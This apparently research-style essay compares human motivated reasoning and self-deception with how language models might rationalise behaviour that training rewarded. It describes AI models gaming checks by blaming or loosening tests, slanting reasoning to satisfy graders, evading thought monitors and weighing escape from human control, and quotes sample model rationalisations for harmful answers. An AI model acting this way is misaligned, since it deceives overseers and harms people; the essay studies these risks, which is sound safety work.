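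Coincidence can also look like a plan. Suppose Joe drives home from work 250 times a year, takes the scenic route on 50 of those evenings because he likes the view, and relapses on two of the 50. His therapist will hear about the two relapses that began with a left turn onto the scenic route, but not about the 48 evenings when he took the same route and didn't relapse.

A record of every drive would help to separate the explanations, especially if the bar closed for repairs partway through. Joe's left turns would continue as before if they had nothing to do with cocaine, but would become rarer if the bar had been attracting him. If he also started having errands near another place where people sold cocaine, that would be good evidence that his desire was directing flexible planning. A therapist reviewing one relapse with one patient can't make that comparison.

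Patients' accounts of their relapses suggest that hidden plans are not the usual cause. In the analysis that Larimer and colleagues describe, bad moods and conflicts with other people set off more than half of relapses, and social pressure set off more than a fifth. Few people start a quarrel to have a reason to drink, though some might. Marlatt and colleagues propose only that some clients set themselves up, "perhaps unknowingly", and say that in many cases, perhaps most, the client was unprepared for something unexpected.

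### Denial and foresight in addiction

Pickard (2016), in *Denial in Addiction*, argues that the usual medical definition of addiction as compulsive drug use is mostly wrong, because people with addictions respond to incentives. They frequently choose money over a drug in laboratory studies, and small prizes for clean urine samples help them abstain. Most stop without treatment in their late twenties or early thirties, as they take on jobs and children.

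If people with addiction can stop, it is puzzling that so many continue while the drug ruins their health and their families. Some care too little about themselves for the damage to deter them. Others get relief from a miserable life, or give too little weight to future harm. Pickard adds that some do not believe the drug is causing the damage, and defines denial as failing to believe something because believing it would be painful, despite evidence that would ordinarily be enough.

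One man in Pickard's paper drank two and a half weeks after a haemorrhage in his oesophagus, although his doctor had told him that drinking again would kill him. He had persuaded himself that the warning didn't apply to him because scar tissue is stronger than ordinary tissue, so he now had "a super esophagus". He constructed a justification in the way Kunda describes. Pickard thinks the pain that people avoid in this way comes partly from what they would have to do if they admitted the truth, which for this man was to stop drinking.

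A person can hold a false belief about a drug without being in denial. Suppose a man drinks because he is unhappy in his marriage, and the drinking makes the marriage worse. If he stops for a month, the marriage will probably not recover, and he could reasonably conclude that drink was not the problem. Some evidence also suggests that addiction impairs people's general ability to notice their own errors and losses. Pickard compares such a person to someone hard of hearing in a noisy restaurant, whereas a person in denial is more like a cancer patient who refuses to believe the prognosis. The man with the scar is more like the cancer patient. He had brought home photographs of his oesophagus to remind himself of the danger, so he evidently knew about it and then had to argue against what he knew.

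In other cases, people don't argue themselves into the act. An account from Alcoholics Anonymous describes a sober man who walked into a dining room, thought a couple of cocktails would be nice, and ordered them as carelessly as if they were ginger ale. He made no excuse, because the consequences did not come to mind. This is closer to goal shielding or habit than to motivated reasoning.

Denial biases judgement, but Pickard also mentions that some people with addictions plan ahead by choosing to go through withdrawal. This lowers their tolerance, so that they will need less of the drug afterwards and spend less on it. They accept days of misery now for cheaper drug use later, the reverse of the impatience that Loewenstein's account of craving would predict. This is also recruited planning, since they are managing a whole period of their lives for the sake of the drug. An outsider could mistake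 their motive, because an honest attempt to quit that ends in relapse also lowers tolerance. But people who do it on purpose know their aim and have no need to deceive themselves about it, unlike the man with the super oesophagus, who deceived himself thoroughly and planned very little.

### Embezzlers who were "borrowing"

Embezzlement is more useful than addiction for this question because it requires hiding something from an employer and nearly always takes some planning. The criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed people imprisoned for it and published the results as *Other People's Money* in 1953. Cressey (1952), in *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory*, reports about 65 prisoners in Illinois, 20 in California and 40 at a federal prison in Indiana. Wells (2013), in *Corporate Fraud Handbook*, puts the total at about 200.

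Cressey concluded that trusted people steal when three conditions hold. They have a financial problem they feel they can't tell anyone about, they see that they could solve it secretly by misusing their position, and they can describe the act in a way that lets them go on thinking of themselves as trustworthy. The most familiar description is that they are borrowing the money. Some of the prisoners he interviewed had "borrowed" for a long time without taking more than they thought they could repay, and they did not consider themselves criminals in any sense. Others told Cressey that they had thought such things dishonest in earlier jobs, but that this time "it did not seem dishonest at first".

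A person's description of what they are doing can become false without them deciding to lie. Suppose a bookkeeper with $3,000 in savings takes $200 a month, means to pay it back, and calls this borrowing. For fifteen months she could repay everything from her savings. In the sixteenth month she owes $3,200 and can't. That month feels no different to her from the one before, and she still calls it borrowing.

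She was hiding it from the first month, though. Secrecy is part of Cressey's second condition, so his embezzlers were excusing and concealing what they did from the start. They believed that they were borrowing, and they also knew that their employers must not find out. People can sincerely excuse an act and still deliberately hide it, because they can be mistaken about whether it is wrong while knowing who would object.

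The prisoners used ordinary skills. Cressey had expected to find that they learned their methods from other criminals, but he rejected the idea after the interviews. All but one of the prisoners said anyone in their position could have done the same. An accountant said he knew the methods because his professional training had taught him to detect and prevent embezzlement. Cressey adds that the embezzlers usually needed their skill to conceal the theft, since taking the money was easy. This is the clearest evidence in the section that a narrow desire can turn general abilities to dishonest use, even in people nobody taught to be dishonest.

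### Whether the excuse comes first

All of Cressey's prisoners had already committed the crime, and such a sample can make an excuse seem more important than it was. Suppose 1,000 trusted employees are secretly in debt, and 800 of them have thought they could borrow from the till. Eight of those 800 take money, as do two of the other 200. The rate is 1% in both groups, so the thought of borrowing makes no difference. But if a criminologist interviewed the ten thieves, eight of them would mention borrowing.

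Cressey tried to address this problem by asking prisoners why they had not stolen in earlier jobs, which compares each prisoner with his own past. Some said they had no need to then, and others said the idea had never occurred to them. The comparison is sensible, but it depends on what a prisoner remembers, and a convicted thief has good reason to remember that he meant to pay the money back. Cressey also left out people who had taken their jobs in order to steal, so it is not surprising that those who remained saw themselves as basically honest.

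Klenowski and Copes (2013), in *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, repeated the study with 25 men in federal prisons. About half did not mention a problem they couldn't share, so that condition doesn't seem to be necessary. The men's accounts strongly supported the importance of excuses, but they again came from prisoners looking back.

*Techniques of Neutralization* (Sykes and Matza, 1957) extended the idea from embezzlers to delinquents in general. Sykes and Matza argued that most offenders accept ordinary morality and use excuses to avoid feeling guilty. *The Making of a Mismarker*, an essay on a banker's fraud, lists their five kinds of excuse. Offenders may deny that they were responsible, that anyone was hurt, or that the victim deserved better. They may also condemn their accusers or claim they acted out of loyalty to someone else.

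Wells describes stealing from a clothes shop where he worked as a student. The owner suspected him of theft and made him lower his trousers to prove that he was hiding nothing. Wells had been honest until then, but over the next few months he stole clothes and, with some of the other staff, a large display case. The owner never found out, so this is a rare report from someone who was not caught. Wells thought the owner deserved it, but he knew that he was stealing and tried to steal as much as he could. An excuse of this kind doesn't require a false belief about the facts.

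Offenders can know an excuse before their first offence, which is a reply to critics of the theory who point out that there is no guilt to neutralize at that stage. Cressey quotes an anthropologist's story about Buddhist fishermen in Burma, who must not kill. They said that they only put the fish on the bank to dry after their long soaking in the river, and that if the fish were foolish enough to die there, it was their own fault. A young fisherman would have known this excuse before he caught anything. When Cressey asked the embezzlers where they had got their excuses, at least 80% could not name a source, as one would expect if such excuses are widely shared.

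Researchers can test directly whether accepting excuses leads to offending, or the reverse, by interviewing the same people more than once. In the first case, young people who accept more excuses at the first interview should go on to offend more than others with the same record so far. In the second, those with worse records should come to accept more excuses by the second interview. *Rationalizing Delinquency* set out to compare the two effects, using data on 626 young people in New Hampshire, because criminologists had paid too little attention to how offending affects excuses. In 1994, Robert Agnew had found some support for the idea that excuses lead to offending, in a national survey of American teenagers. Those who accepted excuses for violence were more violent later, especially if they disapproved of violence in general and had delinquent friends.

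Tests of the theory have given mixed results. The same person could easily make excuses both before and after stealing, because an excuse made up after a first theft is available before the second. Excuses may therefore better explain why people keep stealing than why they start. They should also matter most to people who are otherwise law-abiding, since someone who sees nothing wrong with stealing doesn't need them.

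### From a hopeful figure to a false one

Company accounts make it easier to see self-deception turn into deceit, because managers put their beliefs in writing every year. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive overconfidence and the slippery slope to financial misreporting*, studied 49 American firms that the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of misstating their accounts. In about a quarter of the firms, the misstatements met the legal standard for intent. Schrand and Zechman put famous frauds such as Enron and Tyco in this group. In the other three quarters, the first misstatement reflected optimism that was not necessarily deliberate. That optimism made it more likely that managers would later feel compelled to misstate earnings on purpose.

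Suppose a firm earns $90 million a year. In the first year, its manager also counts $10 million of sales that she sincerely expects to close, and reports $100 million. The sales fall through, so in the second year she has to subtract them, which leaves $80 million. Investors again expect at least $100 million, so she is $20 million short. If she invents that amount and subtracts it the year after, she will be $30 million short in the third year. A hopeful person could believe in the first $10 million, but would find it very hard to believe in the last $30 million. By then, an honest report would also expose the earlier misstatements.

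The manager's optimism biased one estimate, and the consequences of that estimate gave her a reason to plan a fraud she hadn't intended at the start. She could then use everything she knew about accounting to make herself look successful.

A first misstatement that doesn't meet the legal standard for intent may still have been deliberate, since a careful liar leaves little proof. The sample also includes only firms that the SEC pursued. It leaves out managers who were just as optimistic but whose sales went through, and those who admitted the shortfall in the second year, so we can't tell from these 49 firms how often optimism leads to fraud. The cases of Joe and Cressey's prisoners have the same limitation, because people who felt the desire but didn't act on it do not become cases.

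Recordings made at the time are much better evidence of what someone knew, and they exist for Kareem Serageldin, a senior trader at Credit Suisse. *The Making of a Mismarker* compares his recorded phone calls with what he later said in court. According to the SEC, his group began to overstate the value of its mortgage investments in August 2007, as the market for them collapsed. In January 2008 he said on the phone, "We should mark these down because someone is going to spot this." He also asked traders at other firms for false valuations that would pass as independent, to reassure colleagues who might have doubts. He adjusted his methods to whatever might expose him and knew whom he was hiding from, so this was both recruited planning and scheming.

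He pleaded guilty but described much milder conduct. He said he had discovered in late 2007 that his subordinates were doing this and had let it continue. He had wanted to protect his reputation, not to make money. He told the judge, "I'm better than my crime." The judge accepted that false valuations were common at the bank and gave him 30 months in prison, well below the 57 the guidelines suggested.

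The essay leaves open whether he was lying to get a shorter sentence or had come to remember it that way. Either way, the excuse he gave in court had not guided him in January 2008. Someone who had heard only the courtroom version would have taken him for a weak man who drifted into wrongdoing by following his staff. For nearly all of Cressey's embezzlers and Marlatt's patients, we have only the account they gave afterward.

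## What carries over from people to language models

Researchers can rerun a language model from any point in its record, so they can test predictions that nobody could test on Cressey's prisoners, who could not be returned to the month before their first theft. The human evidence supports five predictions about models, some much better than others. They are easiest to state for a model in which flawed scoring has produced a drive to have its work marked as finished.

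### Five predictions

A model's reasoning will probably slant towards behaviour that training rewarded. Students who knew their side before they read about the motorcycle accident interpreted the testimony in that side's favour, and reward may give a model something like a side. When its program fails a test, the model will probably think of faults in the test sooner than faults in the program. The slant depends on what training actually rewarded, which may not be what the developers intended or what the model describes as good. People in Thaler's experiment trusted cheerful news about cancer survival no more than gloomy news, so approving of an outcome may not be enough to bias reasoning about it.

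Researchers could test this much as psychologists do when they assign people to sides. They could reward one copy of a model for approving programs and another for finding faults, then show both the same doubtful program. Both copies would need to train on the same mix of good and bad programs. Otherwise the fault-finder might have learned, correctly, that most programs it sees are bad.

The slant should stop where the model can no longer make its behaviour look justified. Kunda's extraverts shifted their view of themselves only as far as their memories allowed. An instruction such as "do not edit the test files" leaves little room for interpretation, whereas "keep the tests in good order" could cover deleting a test that fails. A model that reasons as people do should break the vague rule much more often than the explicit one. If it breaks both equally often and gives no reason, the cause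 is probably something other than motivated reasoning, such as a habit of editing tests.

The same model should read the evidence fairly when it has no stake in the result. If it dismissed its own failed test as a glitch, it should still suspect the program when it sees the same failure in somebody else's work and gains nothing by excusing it. This would distinguish motivated reasoning from incompetence, since a model that doesn't understand tests will misread them no matter who wrote the program. The human evidence is fairly good, since students disagreed much less when they read the testimony before learning which side they were on.

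More capable models should write justifications in which a careful reader finds fewer faults. They won't necessarily be more biased, since sophisticated people seem to be about as biased as others. But a more capable model could justify acting on its drive in more situations, even if the drive is no stronger.

Finally, a model with a narrow drive should make long plans to satisfy it, even in settings unlike those where it acquired the drive. If developers moved the model from programming to running a warehouse, it might arrange for the most lenient inspector to check the stock. This prediction has the weakest support. In the laboratory, cravings mostly interfered with other thinking, and Joe could have reached the bar through a series of small biased choices, without planning to. The best human examples of such planning are the embezzlers, the people who go through withdrawal to make their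 drug cheaper, and Serageldin, the trader who collected false valuations. They knew what they were trying to get, so a model that plans like them may not be deceiving itself either.

### How a model differs from a brain

Most of the evidence from people is about their behavior, so it could also apply to a machine that works differently inside. But several differences between people and language models make some of the predictions more likely to hold and others less likely.

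| People | Current language models | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Learn throughout life | Usually have fixed weights after training | A slant lasts longer, but long plans are less likely |
| Can find a single thought rewarding | Usually get one score for a whole episode | The slant follows the score, and long plans are more likely in familiar tasks |
| Have bodies that keep desires alive | Have drives that depend on the text in view | Fairness without a stake is more likely, and long plans are less likely |
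| Predict and value things with partly separate systems | Use the same weights for both | The slant may be stronger, with less need for justification and less fairness without a stake |
| Reason for themselves and their peers | Learn to satisfy a grader | The grader sets the limit on excuses, and abler models get better at meeting it |
| Make excuses for their own reasons | Have read vast numbers of human excuses | Many apparent confirmations may be imitation |

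The brain's side of this comparison relies heavily on Byrnes's account, which is one researcher's theory.

### Learning and reward

People keep learning from how their excuses turn out. If "one more turn" gets the woman another ten minutes of Civilization, she will probably think of it again tomorrow, and if a short night ruins an important talk, she may stop believing it. Most language models can't change in this way while people are using them. They can use the text they are given, but it doesn't alter their weights. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of a student who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. He thinks a model can imitate the student before or after that month, but can't imitate the learning in a way that would carry over to an entirely new subject.

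If a model's weights are fixed after training, any slant that training produced will remain. People rarely fool themselves about whether they need an umbrella, because they get wet when they are wrong. But if a model's excuse leads to a serious failure in one session, the model will be just as ready to use it in the next, unless something in its context mentions the failure. Fixed weights also make it harder for a drive to organize months of activity, as an addiction can, because the model doesn't gradually get better at serving it. Notes that the model keeps between sessions could partly make up for the fixed weights in both cases.

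The timing of reward also differs. In Byrnes's account, the brain evaluates thoughts as they occur, so a comforting thought can be rewarding in itself. Developers usually score a language model on a finished attempt, and training then strengthens or weakens everything the model wrote along the way.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and earns a point whenever a grader passes its work. In 20 attempts it makes the excuse that a failing test must be broken, and 15 of those pass. Of the other 80, 40 pass, so the average across all 100 is 0.55 points. A common training method makes the text of an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above average. The attempts with the excuse averaged 0.75, so the excuse will become more common. If a stricter grader passed only six of those 20 and the same 40 others, the attempts with the excuse would average 0.30, against 0.46 overall, and the excuse would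 become rarer. An excuse that didn't affect the score would, on average, stay equally common.

A model's slant should follow its scores quite closely, because a conclusion earns no points for being comforting. Models may have no equivalent of the gambler who overrates his lottery ticket for the pleasure of it.

Scoring whole attempts also favours planning. If a model loosens the tests at step three and finishes with a high score at step fifty, training strengthens the entire sequence, including the dull parts. An intense craving has nearly the opposite effect on people, because it makes them impatient for relief. Since training strengthens particular sequences of steps, the model is more likely to follow long plans in tasks that resemble its training. In a warehouse, where there are no tests to loosen, it would have to work out new steps towards the same end.

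### What keeps a drive active

Hunger returns whether or not anyone mentions food. A model has no bodily states like hunger or nicotine withdrawal, so something in the text it is processing has to activate its drive. If a drive to please graders becomes active only when the text mentions scoring, it may lapse during three hours of database work that never mentions it. This makes long plans to satisfy the drive less likely, but it should also make fairness easier to restore. An experimenter can remove a model's stake by deleting a sentence, whereas a student who has agreed to argue for the motorcyclist can't simply forget having agreed.

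The difference is smaller than it looks, because human desires also depend on cues, as the flight crews' craving for cigarettes did. Nearly every task would also cue a drive to have work marked as finished, since nearly every task has an end. A smoker who is imagining a cigarette has less working memory for anything else. A model may not have this problem, because there is no obvious reason why a drive would leave it less able to do other things.

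### Separate systems or shared weights

Someone who wants their wallet to be full still sees that it is empty. In Byrnes's account, this is because failed predictions correct the brain's beliefs, while reward mainly steers attention. Language models lack this division because pretraining adjusts their weights to improve prediction, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the same weights to raise scores. Reward could therefore change what a model treats as true as well as what it attends to.

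Suppose that before reinforcement learning a model correctly estimates that about 10% of failed tests are the fault of the test. If training rewards blaming the test, the estimate might rise to 40%. The model would then be strongly biased, but it would blame the test as readily when other people's programs fail as when its own do, so the prediction about fairness would fail. The model might also need less justification for blaming the test, because training would have changed its estimate, whereas the man with the "super esophagus" had to argue against something he knew.

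How much of this carries over depends on how much reinforcement learning changes a model. Byrnes thinks that language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining, so reinforcement learning would leave most of their picture of the world intact. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objects that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so older evidence that its role is small may soon be out of date.

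### Who the reasoning has to satisfy

People reason partly for an audience that includes themselves. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes that the brain has an "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant to be liked or admired by people we like or admire. Over time it leads to pride and a self-image, and people come to care how they would look to someone who isn't there, even a cartoon character. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. This imagined audience might explain why a woman playing a computer game alone still needs an excuse.

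During reinforcement learning, a model has a grader instead. If the grader only runs the model's program and checks the output, no explanation can raise the score, so training doesn't reward justification. If the grader reads explanations, training rewards whatever persuades it. The model should then be able to slant its reasoning as far as the grader allows, which could be much further than Kunda's dispassionate observer would accept. Byrnes warns that reinforcement learning tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

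More capable models should be better at working out what persuades a grader, so this difference strengthens the prediction that they will write better justifications. It also makes the social theories of self-deception somewhat relevant to models, which have no social ancestors but may have spent much of their training producing answers for others to judge. However, Hutmacher and colleagues favour the view that wishes bias reasoning when they affect a person's sense of identity. If so, a model that only learned to satisfy a grader should be less biased than a person.

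Self-image may not be a reliable protection. Byrnes presents the question as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist says that wanting approval keeps people honest only while they might get caught, so nothing would restrain an AI powerful enough to rule that out. The optimist replies that people also take pride in their virtues and want to look good to figures who could never catch them. Cressey's embezzlers give some support to both sides, since they stole once they saw a way to do it secretly but still had to think of it as borrowing.

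### Excuses copied from people

Pretraining exposes a model to many human excuses. A commenter on *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. Some of that text came from programmers, who often say a test is unreliable after it fails. A model that has learned this pattern can write the same excuse without any drive to finish the task.

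Byrnes points out that people can't imitate as directly as language models do. When a person predicts what someone else will say, she predicts sounds. To say it herself, she needs to send commands to her larynx, and the brain has no simple way to translate predicted sounds into those commands. In a language model, the predicted words become the output.

A language model could show much of the behaviour that the human evidence predicts just by imitating people. People favour their own interests, look for respectable reasons and tend to be harder on other people's excuses than on their own. A model that imitated them well would do the same, and its excuses would get better as its imitation did. This behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model has a drive.

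A better test is to give two copies of a model opposite rewards. Both copies were trained on the same human excuses. If we then reward one for approving programs and the other for finding faults in them, and each produces excuses for doing what we rewarded, imitation alone can't explain the difference.

Researchers can also check by resampling, which here means restarting the model just before its excuse and adding a fact that rules the excuse out, such as proof that the test is reliable. The woman playing Civilization would find another excuse. A model that was only repeating a common phrase would be more likely to go back and fix the program, although a model imitating a stubborn programmer might also find another excuse.

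Both explanations can be true of the same model. Pretraining could supply the excuses, and reinforcement learning could select the ones that raise scores. Cressey's embezzlers similarly took the existing idea of borrowing and used it to excuse their own thefts.

Long plans are harder to explain as imitation. Human writing contains many schemers, so a model may imitate one if its instructions resemble the start of a thriller. But imitation of stock phrases would be a poor explanation for a model that pursued the same unstated goal through hours of ordinary work and found new ways around unexpected obstacles.

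### Byrnes's dilemma

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes expects future AI to have motivated reasoning and guesses that there is no practical way to build a general AI whose desires never affect its beliefs. If an AI can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking and choose what to learn from, he argues, its desires can also direct it away from unwelcome arguments and evidence, so it will be at least somewhat prone to motivated reasoning. If it can't, Byrnes has "a hard time believing" that it will ever do innovative science at a human level. His example of an AI that can't direct its own thinking this way was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

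The first half of the dilemma is plausible. An AI that has time to follow only one of ten leads has to rank them before it knows where they go, so anything that affects the ranking can affect what it ends up believing. But the argument doesn't show how large the bias must be, and "somewhat prone" could mean an effect too small to matter.

The second half can now be tested, because language models have done innovative mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote that he hadn't necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime, and that models can prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples. In October, OpenAI released 372 more papers, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) credited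 with "clever new ideas" in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture. The work included 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

If Byrnes is right, these models must be able to direct their own thinking, so they should be somewhat prone to motivated reasoning. If they can't direct it, he was wrong about what an AI without that ability could achieve.

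The models of 2026 seem to direct their thinking more than GPT-4 did. In a long chain of thought, they choose an approach, abandon it and return to it later, and reinforcement learning has shaped those choices. But they don't choose what their weights learn from, so they meet only part of Byrnes's condition.

A reliable checker can make up for a model's poor judgement, so a proof is not conclusive evidence of self-direction. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving some theorem on each independent attempt, and a computer rejects every wrong proof. After 3,000 attempts, the model has a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of at least one correct proof, even if it can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Blind guessing would have had a far smaller chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis, so the models must have made many sensible choices, though they didn't need to be good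 at judging their own finished work.

Mathematics with checked proofs is also a poor place to look for motivated reasoning. A false proof fails the check however much anyone wants it to pass, so a model gets clear feedback on its errors, as people do when they leave an umbrella at home and it rains. The same model could reason carefully about theorems and still be biased when judging whether it had followed a vague instruction.

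Byrnes could reply that real innovation requires more than this. In early 2026, before these proofs, he told the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* that language models had become more powerful than he would have guessed. He withdrew his earlier prediction that they would "plateau", but still thought they struggled more the further they got from their training data. In his replies to comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines a test in which millions of models are sealed in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He doubts that they would develop whole new sciences and technologies, as people have done since the Stone Age.

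The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said in August that the company's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". That is a real limit, but most human scientists never start a new branch of science either. Byrnes's original argument set the standard at innovative science at a human level, and the models have met it. They therefore probably direct their own thinking well enough for his warning about motivated reasoning to apply to them.

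### Learning to correct the bias

Byrnes thinks future AI will reason in a motivated way, "but maybe it doesn't matter too much". He expects a sufficiently smart AI to notice, as people do, that accurate beliefs are useful, and to learn habits that compensate for the bias. For example, it might routinely look for reasons why its plans could fail. He thinks a smart enough AI would seek out rationality training or reinvent the lessons itself, without developers having to arrange it.

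Whether this happens probably depends on feedback. A model can learn a lot from programs that crash, but much less from a report that plays down a problem nobody ever finds. In people, neither warnings about the bias nor years of legal practice seemed to reduce it. Listing the weaknesses in their own case did help Babcock's students. Developers could require a model to do the same every time, though it might write the list only to satisfy the grader.

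Correcting the bias would also leave the drive in place. Suppose the model with a drive to get its work marked as finished learns to judge that work accurately. It now knows the program is broken and no longer takes the failed test for a glitch. If it still tries to get the program approved, it does so knowingly, which is closer to scheming than what it did before. Its plans would probably also improve, just as the student playing the motorcyclist would have earned more if she had known what the judge was likely to award. Better self-knowledge makes a model safer only if the model also has acceptable aims or some reason not to act on bad ones.

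### Whether safe motives must be human-like

A model's drives may be so unlike a person's that the human evidence is little help. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect current methods to produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives. They argue that a superintelligent AI of this kind would be fatal to humanity, because it would be able to create the world that best satisfied those drives, and that world would be worthless to people.

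Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that the danger is real but the conclusion doesn't follow. Carlsmith calls motives "human-like" if they use human concepts. An AI devoted to making as many paperclips as possible would have human-like motives if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do.

The book's argument applies to an AI that reshapes the world to suit its own long-term aims. Carlsmith says developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. This AI wouldn't need to share human values exactly, but it would need to recognize and reject the forbidden actions.

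To show why an AI's concepts needn't be perfect, Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that leads to the same behaviour in training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts also lead to the same behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Similarly, people can fool image classifiers with doctored pictures that no human would misread, but the classifiers recognize ordinary photographs of cats well enough, including unfamiliar ones. Carlsmith suspects that classifying a cat requires a less exact concept than creating the most catlike image possible, and that refusing a forbidden action is more like classifying.

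A strange drive also has to outweigh everything else that affects the AI's choice. Suppose escaping human control would be worth 10 units to an AI, failing would be worth −5, and an attempt has a 30% chance of success. The expected gain is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5, or −0.5, so the AI has no reason to try. If the chance rises to 60%, the expected gain is 4, and only an aversion to escaping that outweighs this gain will stop the AI. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. Relying on strange drives to restrain AIs smarter than people seems "extremely dangerous" to Carlsmith too.

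Motivated reasoning makes this approach riskier. Carlsmith accepts that an AI that refuses to lie but badly wants some outcome may find a harmful way to get it that doesn't quite count as lying. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. People do something similar when they choose a convenient definition of "sensitive" or "fair". A drive could make schmonesty differ from honesty in just those cases where dishonesty would help the AI get what it wants, whereas random differences might rarely matter. The AI would still sincerely refuse to do anything it regarded as dishonest.

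A commenter on the essay argues that asking how good behaviour carries over to new situations is the wrong way to think about a very smart AI, because it will search for whatever actions achieve its goals. An AI that wanted only reward would behave well while people could control it and stop once it could escape. Carlsmith rightly argues that anyone who treats bad behaviour as evidence should also count good behaviour, but good behaviour is strong evidence only if a dangerous AI would have been unlikely to show it. If a cooperative AI passes some test 99% of the time and a reward-seeking one passes it 98% of the time, a pass is almost no evidence of which kind it is. Many of Cressey's embezzlers also had good records until they saw how to solve their problems in secret.

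The commenter also doubts that current training will make an AI care deeply about norms. People find it rewarding to think of themselves as good, so norms become part of what they want. Developers mostly reward AIs for results, which may teach the AIs to treat norms as limits on how they pursue other goals. A second AI could monitor the first one's thoughts and reward the good ones, but the commenter expects a smart enough AI to develop disobedient thoughts that the monitor couldn't interpret.

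This is a strong objection to relying on good behaviour in AIs that search hard for ways to achieve long-term goals, but it is weaker for models that still get most of their behaviour from imitation. Byrnes, who is far more pessimistic than Carlsmith, says in a forum comment that his argument for expecting ruthless AI doesn't apply perfectly to today's language models, and applied even less to earlier ones. The more developers train models on the results of long tasks, the less those models will resemble Carlsmith's image classifiers, and the more likely a narrow drive is to direct their plans.

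## Experiments on motivated reasoning in language models

Since 2025, researchers have run experiments that bear on four of the five predictions. The easiest prediction to test is that a model's reasoning will slant towards whatever its training rewarded, because researchers can choose what to reward.

### Rewarding a choice and then forbidding it

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained five copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to have different tendencies. One copy earned rewards for answering harmful requests. Two others recommended either a payoff now or a larger one later, and one earned rewards for choosing "now" and the other for "later". The last two chose between a safe option and a gamble, again with opposite rewards.

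Training took ten rounds. In each round, a copy wrote 16 answers to every training question, with some reasoning before each answer. The training algorithm then made the copy more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write answers like the lowest-scoring one. During training, Howe and Carroll tested each copy on about 60 new questions, together with written principles that required the opposite of what it was learning. For example, the copy that was learning to take the payoff now was told to favour long-term benefit.

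All five copies followed the principles less as training went on, and a growing share of their reasoning consisted of strained justifications. One copy defended choosing an immediate payoff by reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year". In one case, the copy that answered harmful requests reasoned that a racist essay would help combat racism by making people angry and so raising awareness.

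A more capable model from Google scored each piece of reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers scored 50 of the same cases by hand. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

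That check is reassuring but narrow, since all 50 cases came from the eighth round of one task. The judge also knew the principles, so it could often tell from the reasoning that the copy was about to break them. Genuine reasoning declined almost in step with obedience, and some of the apparent rise in motivated reasoning may just be disobedience that the judge labeled as motivated reasoning. It would help to have the judge score passages that stop before the conclusion is obvious.

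The experiment's best feature is that it rewarded copies of the model for opposite options. Each copy justified the option it had been rewarded for, which imitation of human excuses alone can't explain. The effect also appeared in harmless tasks, where neither option was shameful. These results are good evidence for the prediction that the slant follows reward, although Howe and Carroll used one small model and ran each experiment once.

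Their results also bear on the prediction that a slant should stop where the model can no longer make its behaviour look justified. The main prompt had each copy give its own view of the right answer before going through the principles, which invites reasoning backwards from that view. When prompted simply to follow the principles rigorously, the copies obeyed more often, but in most tasks their obedience still declined with training. The strained reasoning also led a small AI monitor to approve some answers that it had correctly rejected when shown them alone.

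### Rules the model has already learned

A principle given in a prompt is someone else's rule, whereas Cressey's embezzlers had accepted the rule against theft long before they broke it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) came closer to the embezzlers' situation by first training the rules into the model.

The researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a "constitution" of five rules. These included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. Another rule was to prefer certain cheeses, which made it easy to check that the training had worked. They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, but only if the request was written as a maths problem.

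After 60 steps of this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8% at the start. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then, and by step 120 they were about as harmful as the original. However, 92% of their harmful answers followed an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One model reasoned that a shiv was "just a small weapon", and another that using stolen credit cards was not violent.

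Sykes and Matza's theory of delinquents would predict this difference, since someone who sees nothing wrong with stealing doesn't need an excuse. Khursheed and colleagues also describe a September 2026 study by Colognese and Ward, in which models trained to disapprove of cheating learned to cheat anyway and then showed more motivated reasoning than other models.

Part of the gap may have a more mundane explanation. The constitutional training included examples in which a model considered its rules while reasoning, so it may have taught the model to mention them. The original model often treated a harmful request as an ordinary maths problem and did not discuss rules. A model that discusses its rules and then breaks them will nearly always have to write something that reconciles its answer with the rules.

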